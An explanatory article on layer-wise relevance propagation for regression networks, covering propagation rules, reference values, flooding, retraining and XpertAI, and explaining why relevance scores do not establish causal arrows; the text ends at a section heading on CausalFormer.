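# Relevance propagation for regression models and causal graphs

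## How relevance propagation explains a classifier, and what a causal graph claims

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a neural network. It starts from the network's output for one input and passes that number backward through the layers, dividing the amount that reaches each neuron among the neurons that fed into it. Each input feature ends up with a relevance score, which is its share of the output. LRP was introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, where colouring the pixels by their scores produces a heatmap of the parts of a photograph that contributed to the output "cat".

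Researchers have since applied LRP to networks that predict quantities, such as a person's age or a molecule's energy. Some have also treated the scores as evidence about causes. If series A receives high relevance in a network that forecasts series B, they draw an arrow from A to B. That step needs its own argument, because the scores describe how the network makes its forecast, not whether A causes B in the world.

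Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the method by a constraint and left the algorithm open. The constraint is conservation: relevance must sum to the same total at every layer, and so to the output. This is a weak demand. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could hand the whole output to the first pixel, or spread it evenly over the image, and conserve it perfectly. The useful content is in the rule for dividing. Most versions have this form:

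$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j} z_{jk}} R_k$$

Here k is a neuron whose relevance is already known, j is a neuron in the layer below, and z_jk is the contribution of j to k, which in the simplest case is j's activation times the weight connecting the two. Each neuron k divides its relevance among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, and each neuron j adds up the relevance it receives from all the neurons it contributed to. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

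### The rule by hand

An example network has two inputs, u = 2 and v = 1, and two hidden neurons, P and Q. Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

- P = max(0, u + v) = 3
- Q = max(0, 2u − 3v) = 1
- output = P + 2Q = 5

The output neuron starts with relevance 5. P contributed 3 to it and Q contributed 2, so they receive 3 and 2. Input u supplied 2 of P's 3 units and input v supplied 1, so u gets 2 from P and v gets 1. At Q, the contributions are 4 from u and −3 from v, which sum to 1, so u gets 4/1 × 2 = 8 and v gets −3/1 × 2 = −6. In total, u has relevance 10 and v has −5, which sum to 5, as conservation requires.

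The share of 10 exceeds the output of 5 because Q is the small remainder of two large contributions that nearly cancel, and the division magnifies both. The negative sign correctly indicates that v counts against the output, since setting v to zero raises the output from 5 to 10. But setting u to zero lowers the output only to 1, because Q cannot fall below zero. That is a change of 4, whereas u's relevance was 10. So even in a network this small, conserved scores need not equal the effect of removing an input.

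### Biases, and the epsilon and gamma rules

Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, to their sum. Relevance propagation usually treats the bias as one more neuron in the layer below, with activation 1. Suppose Q has a bias of +1. Then Q = 2, the output is 7, and Q receives relevance 4, which it divides in proportion to the contributions 4, −3 and 1. The inputs still end with 10 and −5, so they account for 5 of the 7 units. The remaining 2 stay with the bias, which has no layer below it to receive them.

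An implementer can instead leave the bias out of the denominator. The inputs' scores then add up to the full total again, but in this example they grow to 18 and −11. Bach and colleagues mention another option, redistributing the bias's share among the inputs afterwards. A claim that LRP "conserves relevance" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the biases were handled.

The version used so far is the basic rule, also known as LRP-0. When the contributions to a neuron almost cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the fractions can grow without bound. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 1 at the hidden neurons of the original network, u gets 5.5 and v gets −2.25. These sum to 3.25, so ε has absorbed 1.75 of the relevance. Q, whose inputs partly cancel, passes on only half of its relevance,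 while P passes on three quarters. The epsilon rule thus damps neurons most strongly where the evidence is weak or contradictory, but relevance is no longer fully conserved.

The gamma rule (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*) favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1 at the hidden neurons, u gets a score of 5.2 and v gets −0.2. As γ grows, the scores approach 4 and +1, so v's score changes sign even though the network stays the same.

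That flip is not necessarily a defect. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, report that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, gives steadier explanations that come closer to Shapley values. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of adding an input over all subsets of the other inputs. Here the Shapley values, with zero standing for a missing input, are 7 for u and −2 for v, and γ = 0.25 reproduces them. (With only two inputs and a fixed total, that takes no more than tuning one knob to match one number.)

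In practice, people use different rules for different layers. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, recommends epsilon for the top layers of an image network and gamma, or a similar rule, for the convolutional layers below. Two studies that both report "LRP scores" may therefore have computed rather different quantities.

### Root points, and why zero suits a classifier

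The rules look like recipes, and at first they were. Their justification came through a second idea in the 2015 paper, the root point: an input near the one being explained at which the function equals zero. Write x for the actual input and x̃ for the root. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term of the sum serves as the relevance of one input. The term multiplies how far the input differs from the neutral case by how sensitive the function is to that difference. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out, so the difference between the two contains only the building.

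This expansion works badly for a whole deep network. Bach and colleagues note that a local search can end at an image that people cannot tell from the original, and such an image explains nothing. The expansion also drops all higher-order terms. When Montavon and colleagues expanded a network with only one hidden layer at a nearby root, a large fraction of the relevance was lost.

Their remedy, deep Taylor decomposition, uses a small Taylor expansion for each neuron instead of one large expansion for the whole network. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations just below it. Samek and colleagues approximate that function as the neuron's own activation times a constant. An active ReLU is linear, so on its active side the expansion has no higher-order terms, and roots are easy to find. For neuron Q, every point with 2u = 3v is a root. The choice of root determines the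 propagation rule. The table shows how Q's relevance of 2 divides for several roots.

| Rule at Q | Reference point (u, v) | Relevance to u | Relevance to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | approaching (0, 0) | 8 | −6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 4 | −3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1.2, 0.8) | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| Gamma, γ very large | (1.5, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest root | (1.85, 1.23) | 0.62 | 1.38 |

Q still equals 0.5 at the epsilon rule's point, so that point is not quite a root, and the stabilizer absorbs the remaining 0.5 of relevance. The last row is a rule that Montavon and colleagues derived for unrestricted inputs, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It gives v a positive score even though v has a negative weight. The shortest way to bring Q to zero is mostly to raise v, so the fact that v is not higher counts in Q's favour. All five rows describe the same neuron at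 the same input, but they differ in the point they compare that input with.

A classifier's overall output can sensibly be compared with the decision boundary. Bach and colleagues assume that a positive output means the object is present and a negative one means it is absent, so the boundary is zero, the "state of maximal uncertainty". If the output is a probability, subtracting 0.5 first puts the boundary at zero. The relevances then explain why the classifier's output is "cat" rather than undecided.

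Montavon and colleagues' own demonstration was technically a regression. They trained a network to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor digit, and 0 if it did not. An output of zero therefore still meant that the target digit was absent. They also held all biases at or below zero, which guarantees that a blank input is a root. A price or temperature forecast has no value that means absence, and Letzgus and colleagues argue that in regression the user has to choose the reference value.

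### In a ReLU network, the basic rule is gradient × input

Gradient × input, a simpler attribution method, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In the worked network, the derivative for u is 1 + 2·2 = 5, and multiplying it by the input of 2 gives 10. The derivative for v is 1 − 2·3 = −5, and multiplying it by the input of 1 gives −5. These scores are exactly the same as the basic rule's, and the match does not depend on the particular numbers in this example.

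*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that relevance propagation in a ReLU network equals input times gradient if the denominator includes the bias. For an active ReLU, that denominator is the neuron's activation. The same activation appears in the numerator one layer up, as part of what the neuron contributed there, so the two cancel. This happens at every hidden layer, and at the top the output's relevance cancels against the output itself. This leaves the input times the product of the weights along each path, summed over all paths through active neurons. That sum of weight products is the derivative. Inactive ReLUs drop out of both methods because their activation and slope are zero. For a purely linear model there is nothing to cancel, and both methods return weight times input.

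*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows how far the result extends. LRP with the epsilon rule applies the chain rule but replaces the slope of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU the two are equal. For tanh the ratio is the average slope between zero and the current value, which is still reasonable. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without bound as the input approaches zero. At an input of 0.01 it is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. In the paper's experiments, epsilon-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid activations, and relevance concentrated on a few features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses the ReLU equivalence to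 treat the two methods as one. The proof does not cover the attention layers of a transformer, which need their own propagation rules.

This limits what the basic rule can show, because in a ReLU network its scores contain no more than the gradient at one point times the input. A conclusion that would be rash to draw from gradient × input is just as rash when drawn from these LRP scores. The scores also implicitly compare the input with a baseline of all zeros. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that such a baseline may not be neutral and may even lie outside the data. Zero is a plausible neutral value for a pixel, where it means black, but not for blood pressure.

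### What an arrow in a causal graph means

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, and an arrow from A to B means that B would change if someone intervened to set A to a different value while holding the other variables in the graph fixed. The data-generating graph shows which variables directly cause which in the system that produced the data. It implies the results of experiments, including ones nobody has run.

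A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, a falling barometer reading predicts a storm quite well, but pushing the needle down doesn't change the weather.

The economist Clive Granger proposed Granger causality in 1969, adapting an earlier definition by Norbert Wiener. Series A Granger-causes series B if adding A's past to B's own past and the pasts of the other available series improves the prediction of B. The classic test requires no intervention. It fits two linear forecasts of B, one with A's past and one without, and checks whether the first has reliably smaller errors.

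Because the forecast uses only the available information, a finding of Granger causality is relative to the variables measured. Suppose a hidden series drives A after one step and B after two. A's past then helps predict B, and the test will indicate Granger causality from A to B. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) describes this case and notes that manipulating one of the two series would leave the other unchanged. If the hidden series is measured and its past is added to the forecast, A's past may no longer improve the prediction. Inferring the data-generating graph from Granger causality therefore requires further assumptions about unmeasured variables.

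### Three things a relevance score might describe

Samek and colleagues hope, as do many users of these methods, that knowing which genes a network relies on to predict patients' survival may help to uncover unknown causal relationships. The same chapter discusses "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the questioner's body language. One competition-winning image model recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, a shortcut that LRP helped to expose. The relevance assigned to the tag was correct, because the network did use it, but it gave no clue to what makes something a horse.

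The two readings of that heatmap concern different objects, and a third object is easy to confuse with them.

- The **data-generating graph** belongs to the world. One tests a claim about it by intervening on the system: silencing a gene, say, and measuring the others.
- The **input-output dependence** of a trained network is the set of inputs that change its output when they are changed. One tests it by altering an input and running the network again.
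- The **internal computation graph** records which components inside the network affect which others, and how strongly. One tests it by altering a neuron or a weight and watching the rest.

A network's internal paths, the dependence of its output on its inputs, and the causal relations in the world can easily differ. The horse classifier's output depends on the copyright tag, but the tag does not cause a horse to be in the image. A network that computes max(0, u) − max(0, u) has two internal paths from u to the output, yet its output is always zero and so does not depend on u. If two measured series are nearly identical and only one is a cause, a network can forecast well from the other one, and its behaviour then does not reveal the real causal arrow.

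LRP computes its scores from the weights and activations in a network's internal computation graph. With the basic rule and ReLUs, the scores are equivalent to gradient × input, so they also reflect how the output depends on the input, though only for small changes around one input. The derivation does not involve the system that produced the data. LRP examines a single network that had every series available, so its scores do not directly measure even Granger causality, which compares the best forecast with a series against the best forecast without it.

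### Scoring a graph against the truth

Researchers can test the claim that relevance recovers causal arrows when they know the true graph, most often because they simulated the data. They usually start with binarization, which turns continuous scores into present or absent edges, and then compare the result with the true graph. Precision is the fraction of drawn edges that are real, and recall is the fraction of real edges that the method drew. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. If a method draws 8 edges, 6 of them correct, and the true graph has 10, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67.

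Two other measures evaluate the ranking of all possible edges without binarization. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen real edge scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each position in the ranked list where a real edge appears.

AUROC and average precision can give very different impressions on sparse graphs. With 100 variables and 200 real edges among 9,900 possible ones, a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 but an average precision of only about 0.02. A method can therefore have a good AUROC even when most of the edges at the top of its list are wrong.

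## Explaining a predicted quantity against a chosen reference value

Letzgus and colleagues adapted LRP to networks that predict a price, an age or an energy, where there is no decision boundary to serve as a natural zero. They start from the differences between regression and classification in the scores and in the question a user wants answered.

A classifier's raw output is an abstract number, so people usually look at the pattern in its heatmap and ignore the magnitudes. A regression network instead predicts a quantity with a unit, such as dollars or kilojoules. If the attribution method conserves relevance, each input's score is an amount in that unit, so a chemist can add up the scores of a group of atoms and treat the total as that group's energy. Multiplying any attribution method's scores by the right constant will make them add up to the prediction, but it won't make them meaningful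 amounts. Rescaling the target to make training easier does no harm if the output is converted back to the original unit before it is explained. But if the network predicts the logarithm of a price, the scores add up to a log price, and there is no simple way to convert them to dollars.

Users also have to choose a reference value, written ỹ, to compare the prediction with. Someone who asks why a network predicts a value of 1,200 dollars for an item may want to know why the item is worth anything at all, or why it is worth more than its usual 1,000 dollars. Standard LRP implicitly uses a reference value of zero, so its scores mostly reflect whatever makes the item worth anything.

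A reference value of zero is sometimes good enough. Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, applied ordinary LRP to a network that predicts a knot's hyperbolic volume from its Jones polynomial. They used LRP to identify which aspects of the polynomial the network relied on, and this helped them find a short formula whose average error is 2.86% on the first 1.7 million knots. They could check the formula directly against known volumes, so their result did not depend on the exact size of any relevance score. The reference matters a great deal when the scores themselves are the result, as when a price is divided among its causes.

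### An auction with two bidders

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which the item sells for the highest bid. One bidder offers 1,100 and the other 900, so the price is max(1100, 900) = 1,100.

When the price is measured from zero, both bidders deserve credit for it. Shapley values split that credit, with a bid of zero standing for an absent bidder. The higher bidder would bring in 1,100 alone and add 200 if the other bidder were already there, which averages to 650. The lower bidder would bring in 900 alone and add nothing after the higher one, which averages to 450.

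Now suppose the seller will not sell the item for less than 1,000. The seller then gains 100, all of it from the higher bidder, because the lower bidder would not have met the base price. With ỹ = 1,000, the explanation should therefore attribute 100 to the higher bidder and 0 to the lower bidder.

Explaining a classifier for "price above 1,000" instead could give contributions that don't add up to the price difference, because many functions share that boundary. If P is the price, both P²/1000 and tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 cross 1,000 exactly where P does. At a price of 1,100, the first exceeds 1,000 by 210 and the second by 1, so an explanation would divide up 210 units or 1 unit rather than the 100 the seller gained.

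### Why changing the last bias is not enough

The function to explain is now

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

and the obvious plan is to apply an existing method to g. For Shapley values this fails because the constant cancels out. Each Shapley value averages differences between two outputs, and subtracting 1,000 from both leaves the difference as it was. The bidders still get 650 and 450, which add up to 1,100, although g is only 100.

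Two bids of zero are a root point of f but not of g. g has many root points, and they give different Shapley values. If an absent bidder counts as bidding 1,000, the values are 100 and 0. If the higher bidder's absence counts as a bid of zero and the lower bidder's as a bid of 1,000, they are 150 and −50. Letzgus and colleagues mention averaging over many root points, which takes more computation. They also suggest clipping, which means explaining max(0, g(x)) instead. Two bids of zero are a root point of the clipped function, and its Shapley values are 100 and 0, the intuitive answer. But clipping works only if the reference lies between zero and the prediction, and it slightly changes the function.

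LRP does not need a root point in input space, but it runs into a similar problem inside the network. For two positive bids, this small network computes the maximum:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2)^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2-x_1)^+$$

where the superscript + stands for a ReLU. The three hidden activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. Halved, they contribute 1,000 (the average bid), 100 (half the gap between the bids) and 0.

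Under the α1β0 rule, which the gamma rule approaches as γ grows, only positive contributions receive relevance. The average neuron then gives 550 of its 1,000 to the higher bidder and 450 to the lower, and the difference neuron gives all of its 100 to the higher bidder. The totals are 650 and 450, the same as the Shapley values at reference zero.

The simplest way to turn this into a network for g is to add a bias of −1,000 to the output neuron. The output falls to 100, but the hidden neurons still contribute 1,000 and 100 to it. If the denominator includes the bias, each neuron receives what it contributed, so the scores below the last layer don't change. The bidders again get 650 and 450, and the bias keeps −1,000 as an unexplained term. Leaving the bias out of the denominator makes the scores sum to 100, but only by shrinking them all by the same factor. The bidders then get 59.1 and 40.9,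 so the lower bidder still receives about two fifths of the gain, even though that bid added nothing to it.

The network's internal representation is the obstacle because its largest neuron represents the average bid, and changes after that neuron don't affect how it divides its relevance among its inputs. Letzgus and colleagues therefore change the representation, either by retraining the network or by rewriting its last layers.

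### Retraining on a band of outputs

For the first remedy, they train a second network ĝ, with parameters θ, to reproduce g on examples near the reference:

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \sum_n \big(\hat{g}(x_n;\theta) - g(x_n)\big)^2 \cdot 1_{\{\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\}}$$

The last factor is 1 for an example whose shifted output lies between the two limits and 0 otherwise, so examples far from the reference don't affect training. This is meant to make the network develop features that distinguish, say, a price of 1,100 from one of 1,000, without using capacity on what distinguishes either from zero. Training could instead just shift the last bias, so Letzgus and colleagues freeze the top-layer biases or add a penalty.

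Retraining works for any architecture and keeps the prediction's unit. But it requires suitable training data and a new training run for each reference value, and the explanation describes the new network, not the original. If the new data are too limited, the new network may make the same predictions using shortcuts that the original never used. It may also drop a shortcut that the original did use, and the explanation would then hide a flaw the user was looking for.

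### Rewriting the last layers

The second remedy, restructuring, leaves the function alone. It assumes that the network ends in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, which many image networks do. Instead of subtracting the reference at the output, one subtracts it from the activations a_j of the last hidden layer:

$$y - \tilde{y} = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\,w_j + b \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j w_j = \tilde{y}$$

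Many choices of the reference activations ã_j satisfy the equation. Letzgus and colleagues choose them by a rule they call flooding. They set each ã_j to the amount by which a_j exceeds a common level t, or to zero if it does not exceed t, and adjust t until the equation holds. The difference a_j − ã_j, which remains to be explained, is then the original activation capped at t. They reason that large activations usually represent coarse effects, such as the average bid, and small ones represent fine differences. The cap removes most of a large activation and little or none of a small one.

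In the auction, t = 100 works because it gives reference activations of 1,900, 100 and 0, and half their sum is the required 1,000. The activations left to explain fall from (2000, 200, 0) to (100, 100, 0). Before flooding, the average neuron contributed ten times as much as the difference neuron, but afterwards they contribute 50 each.

One more step is necessary, because a neuron that outputs a ReLU minus a constant does not fit the usual propagation rules. With ρ for the ReLU and z_j for the neuron's input sum, the identity

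$$\rho(z_j) - \tilde{a}_j = \rho(z_j - \tilde{a}_j) + \rho(-z_j) - \rho(-z_j + \tilde{a}_j)$$

turns each shifted neuron into three ordinary ones. (If z_j is above ã_j, only the first term is active. If it lies between zero and ã_j, only the last one is, and if it is negative, the last two combine to −ã_j.) The last hidden layer triples in size, and the network still computes g exactly.

With the α1β0 rule, the average neuron's 50 now splits into 27.5 for the higher bidder and 22.5 for the lower bidder, and the difference neuron's 50 goes entirely to the higher bidder. Their totals are 77.5 and 22.5.

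| Explanation | Reference | Bidder at 1,100 | Bidder at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | 650 | 450 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0 | 650 | 450 |
| The same scores, rescaled | 1,000 | 59.1 | 40.9 |
| Flooding, positive contributions only | 1,000 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Flooding, gamma rule with γ = 2.5 | 1,000 | 92.8 | 7.2 |
| Shapley values of the clipped function | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

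The gamma row omits the biases from the denominators. It is closer to the intuitive answer because the lower bidder's negative contribution to the difference neuron still affects the result.

Restructuring helps only with a propagation rule that departs from the gradient. It leaves the function unchanged apart from the constant, so the gradient stays the same, and under the basic rule with biases in the denominators, LRP in a ReLU network is gradient × input. Under that rule, the bidders would get 1,100 and 0 with or without restructuring, and −1,000 would remain at the biases.

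The result also depends on flooding, which is a heuristic. Reference activations of (2000, 0, 0) satisfy the same equation and leave only the difference neuron to explain, so the α1β0 rule gives the bidders exactly 100 and 0. Reference activations of (1800, 200, 0) also satisfy it but leave only the average neuron, and the bidders get 55 and 45. Even with ỹ fixed, the choice of reference activations can move nearly half of the gain from one bidder to the other.

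### Tests on five small datasets

Letzgus and colleagues tested this beyond a toy example by training networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs on five datasets with up to 13 inputs. Three were synthetic: the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function, and Friedman's function, a common nonlinear benchmark. The other two contained disease progression in 442 diabetes patients and 506 house values in Boston. With so few inputs, they could compute Shapley values for the clipped function, which they used as the standard for comparison.

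The experiment compared retraining and restructuring, both followed by LRP with γ = 2.5 in the first layer, with two corrections of ordinary LRP scores that need little computation. One correction subtracts an equal share of the reference value ỹ from each input's score, and the other multiplies every score by (y − ỹ)/y, where y is the predicted value. The error is the mean squared difference from the Shapley values, divided by the same error for random scores that add up to the correct total, so a value of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives the errors for a reference value halfway between the output at zero input and the highest output.

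| Dataset | Scaled LRP scores | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Subtracting an equal part from every score did very badly, with an error up to 47 times that of random scores. Averaged over all datasets and references, the error was more than 22% lower with restructuring than with scaling, and 17% lower with retraining than with scaling. Restructuring's error was about 17% lower than scaling's at the lowest reference, 26% lower at the middle one and 23% lower at the highest. Restructuring also had a lower error than retraining in nine of the fifteen combinations of dataset and reference, but the differences were mostly within the spread across ten repetitions.

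The improvement is consistent but moderate, and a simple rescaling already closes most of the gap between random scores and the standard. The Shapley values used as the standard depend on the chosen root points. The test covers only predictions above the reference, because clipping requires that.

Restructuring also beat scaling by a wider margin in networks with only 20 hidden neurons than in larger ones. Letzgus and colleagues explain that a large network can spread one coarse effect over many neurons, each with a small activation, which flooding then wrongly treats as many fine effects.

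### Faces and molecules

Letzgus and colleagues next restructured a large image network that predicts age from photographs of faces. They explained its predictions for people aged 1, 50 and 96, each against references of 10, 40 and 80 years. Every facial feature of the 96-year-old counted towards a higher age when the reference was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did when it was 80. The 50-year-old's face had no strongly positive or negative regions against a reference of 40, which suggests that the network detected nothing unusual for that age group.

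For the baby, a higher reference value increased the relevance assigned to the hat, perhaps because the network treated it as white hair, though this interpretation rests on a single photograph. Explaining why a face looks younger than the reference also required a modified flooding rule, which lowers neurons with negative weights by t and raises those with positive weights by a quarter of t. The five-dataset benchmark does not cover this case.

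The second demonstration used a retrained version of SchNet, a graph neural network that predicts how much energy it takes to pull a molecule apart into separate atoms. Chemists expect most of that energy to be in the bonds, with more in double bonds than in single ones. With a zero reference, a variant of LRP for graph networks assigned most of the energy to the atoms, so the different bonds were hard to tell apart in a heatmap of paracetamol. Retraining SchNet against the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds made the double bond and the aromatic ring stand out clearly. Across 100 molecules, stronger bonds received more energy in both networks, but the atoms received a smaller share in the retrained one.

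They also stretched a carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångströms in another molecule. The retrained network's heatmap changed visibly around that bond, while the original's hardly changed. However, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts for the stretched molecule and the retrained one predicted 2.46, about 70% more, although both were accurate to within 0.02 electronvolts on ordinary molecules. The retrained network's heatmap may therefore be sharper partly because that network reacts more strongly to stretching. This illustrates the risk of retraining, which is that a heatmap of the retrained network does not necessarily explain the original.

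Restructuring avoids this risk but has a practical limit of its own. The reference activations depend on the output neuron's weights, so each output needs its own restructured network. A network that forecasts twenty series would need twenty, each with a sensible reference for its series. (CausalFormer, a forecasting network, deals with the zero reference in a different way.)

### Choosing a baseline input instead

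Many attribution methods let users choose a whole baseline input, and the network's output for that input is the reference value. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, did this with a climate network. The network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures from a climate simulation and estimates that year's global mean temperature without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. Its output for the simulated year 2022 was 15.4°C.

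They explained that figure with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. They also used Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. The two methods agreed almost perfectly when they shared a baseline, but different baselines led to very different maps:

- With a map of all zeros, for which the network predicts about 0°C, most of the relevance fell between 55° south and 55° north. The network has learned that the heat stored at those latitudes keeps the planet well above freezing.
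- With the average map for 1850–1880, which gives 14.1°C, the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas and the midlatitude oceans stood out.
- With the map for 2025, which gives 15.7°C, the scores were small and added up to −0.3°C. A strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map received no particular relevance, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.
- With the average map for 2070–2100, which gives 18°C, most of the globe had negative scores.

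The high latitudes received little relevance in the comparison with 1850–1880, even though they had warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable signal of global warming. If so, relying less on them would make sense for forecasting. Low relevance in the Arctic therefore does not indicate low warming there.

A baseline input carries more information than a reference value, and that information can change the explanation even for a linear model. For example, f = x₁ + x₂ has an output of 1,100 at the input (600, 500). The baselines (500, 500) and (600, 400) both have an output of 1,000, but x₁ explains the whole difference from the first baseline and x₂ explains the whole difference from the second. Users who specify only the reference value 1,000 leave the choice of baseline to the method, usually without knowing it.

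### XpertAI and output ranges

*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) replaces the single reference value with a set of output ranges. It appends a layer of "range experts" to the network, each of which outputs the part of the prediction that falls within its range of width τ. With τ = 1,000, a predicted auction price of 1,100 splits into 1,000 from the expert for 0 to 1,000 and 100 from the expert for 1,000 to 2,000. If the original prediction is positive, the experts' outputs add up to it, so the prediction stays the same.

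A user's question then becomes a weighted sum of experts. In the auction, the upper expert is the clipped function from before, with Shapley values of 100 and 0. The lower expert's values are 550 and 450. These add up to the original 650 and 450, so the decomposition shows how much of each bidder's score belongs to each part of the price. If an attribution method is linear, as Shapley values are, one can explain each expert once and combine the explanations for any question.

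All the experts compute their values from the single output y, so LRP has to pass relevance from any of them through y first, and the relevance then spreads through the network in the same proportions. This is another form of the problem with the last bias. XpertAI therefore trains a surrogate for the top of the network, with a separate output for each range. Each surrogate output has to match its expert within the range and only be on the correct side of it elsewhere. Training switches off activations at random so that the surrogate learns to rely on the same features as the original. Letzgus (2024), in *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, presents XpertAI as an extension of retraining and restructuring. For LRP it is closer to retraining, and it also requires checking that the new layers preserve the original strategy.

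For people whose predicted age was above 77, ordinary LRP gave the mouth region a positive score in the age network, meaning that it made them look older. The expert for the highest range gave it a negative score. To find out which was right, the researchers covered the mouths with the mouth of an average, younger face. In many of the photographs the predicted age went up, whereas covering the eyes in the same way consistently lowered it. The negative score therefore reflected a real feature of the network's behaviour that ordinary LRP had hidden. This test is better evidence than a plausible heatmap because it involved changing the input and running the network again.

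They also tested a case where the correct amounts were known. They took two years of data from a wind turbine and reduced the recorded power as if the turbine had not quite faced the wind. The largest misalignment they simulated, 15 degrees, reduces power by about 10%. Because they had added the losses themselves, they knew how many kilowatts an explanation should attribute to each misalignment. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated the losses, while LRP with five range experts was much closer on average. An operator can act on such numbers only if their size is right, so this tests the claim about units more directly than the face photographs do.

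In a third example, a network predicted the ratings of about 1,700 Spanish red wines from price, year and other features. Price was by far the most important feature in explaining why an excellent wine received a high score at all, but it had almost no importance in explaining what separates an excellent wine from a good one. The paper half-jokingly advises shoppers to avoid the cheapest bottles in the supermarket, but to ask a wine seller if they want something excellent. This advice assumes that the features the network uses are what make wine good. The attributions cannot support that assumption, since raising the price of a bottle, for example, does not improve the wine.

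The evaluation on five datasets measured how quickly the output changed as inputs were replaced, in order of their scores, with values from real examples whose outputs were near the reference. XpertAI improved this measure for LRP by 51% on a set of handwritten digits turned into a regression problem, by 20% on the wine data and by 13% on Friedman's function, but by only 2.5% on Californian house prices and 3.8% on the diabetes data. Integrated Gradients gained between 2% and 11%. The larger gains for LRP make sense, because Integrated Gradients already had the average input as its baseline, while ordinary LRP had no way to take the context into account.

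### The reference built into each rule

Each LRP rule implies a root point for every neuron, whatever reference value the user chooses for the output. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, consider what this means for regression. Under the α1β0 rule, inputs that oppose the output receive no relevance. This may suit a question about what drives extreme rainfall, but in most weather problems the outcome is a balance between opposing processes, and ignoring one side distorts the answer. The explanation of the age network also used this rule in the convolutional layers.

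Studies differ in how they treat the signs of attribution scores. The benchmark *BEExAI* (2024) ranks features in regression by the absolute size of their scores, because positive and negative contributions can both bring a prediction closer to its target. Higgs and colleagues found that signs separated different kinds of attribution most clearly, so ranking by absolute size discards useful information.

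Higgs and colleagues draw their evidence from the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that produce chaotic motion and serve as a simple model of weather. They trained a ReLU network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead. Because they knew the equations, they could also compute how the true future state depends on the present one. They multiplied those true sensitivities by the current state to get the scores that gradient × input would produce for a perfect model. LRP with the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with the network's gradient × input scores, while the correlation for the α1β0 rule was 0.68. They conclude that regression still lacks a theoretical basis for choosing among the rules. Until there is one, users can at least disclose their choices, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes the exact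 output explained and the baseline.

The scores may not describe the system correctly even when the network forecasts well. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, yet its scores matched the true ones least in the stable parts of the system, where its forecasts were most accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors hardly grow there, so a network can get the influence of each variable wrong and still predict the next state well. The scores were closer to the truth in the unstable region between the system's two lobes, where forecasting is harder.

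## CausalFormer's propagation rule for forecasts

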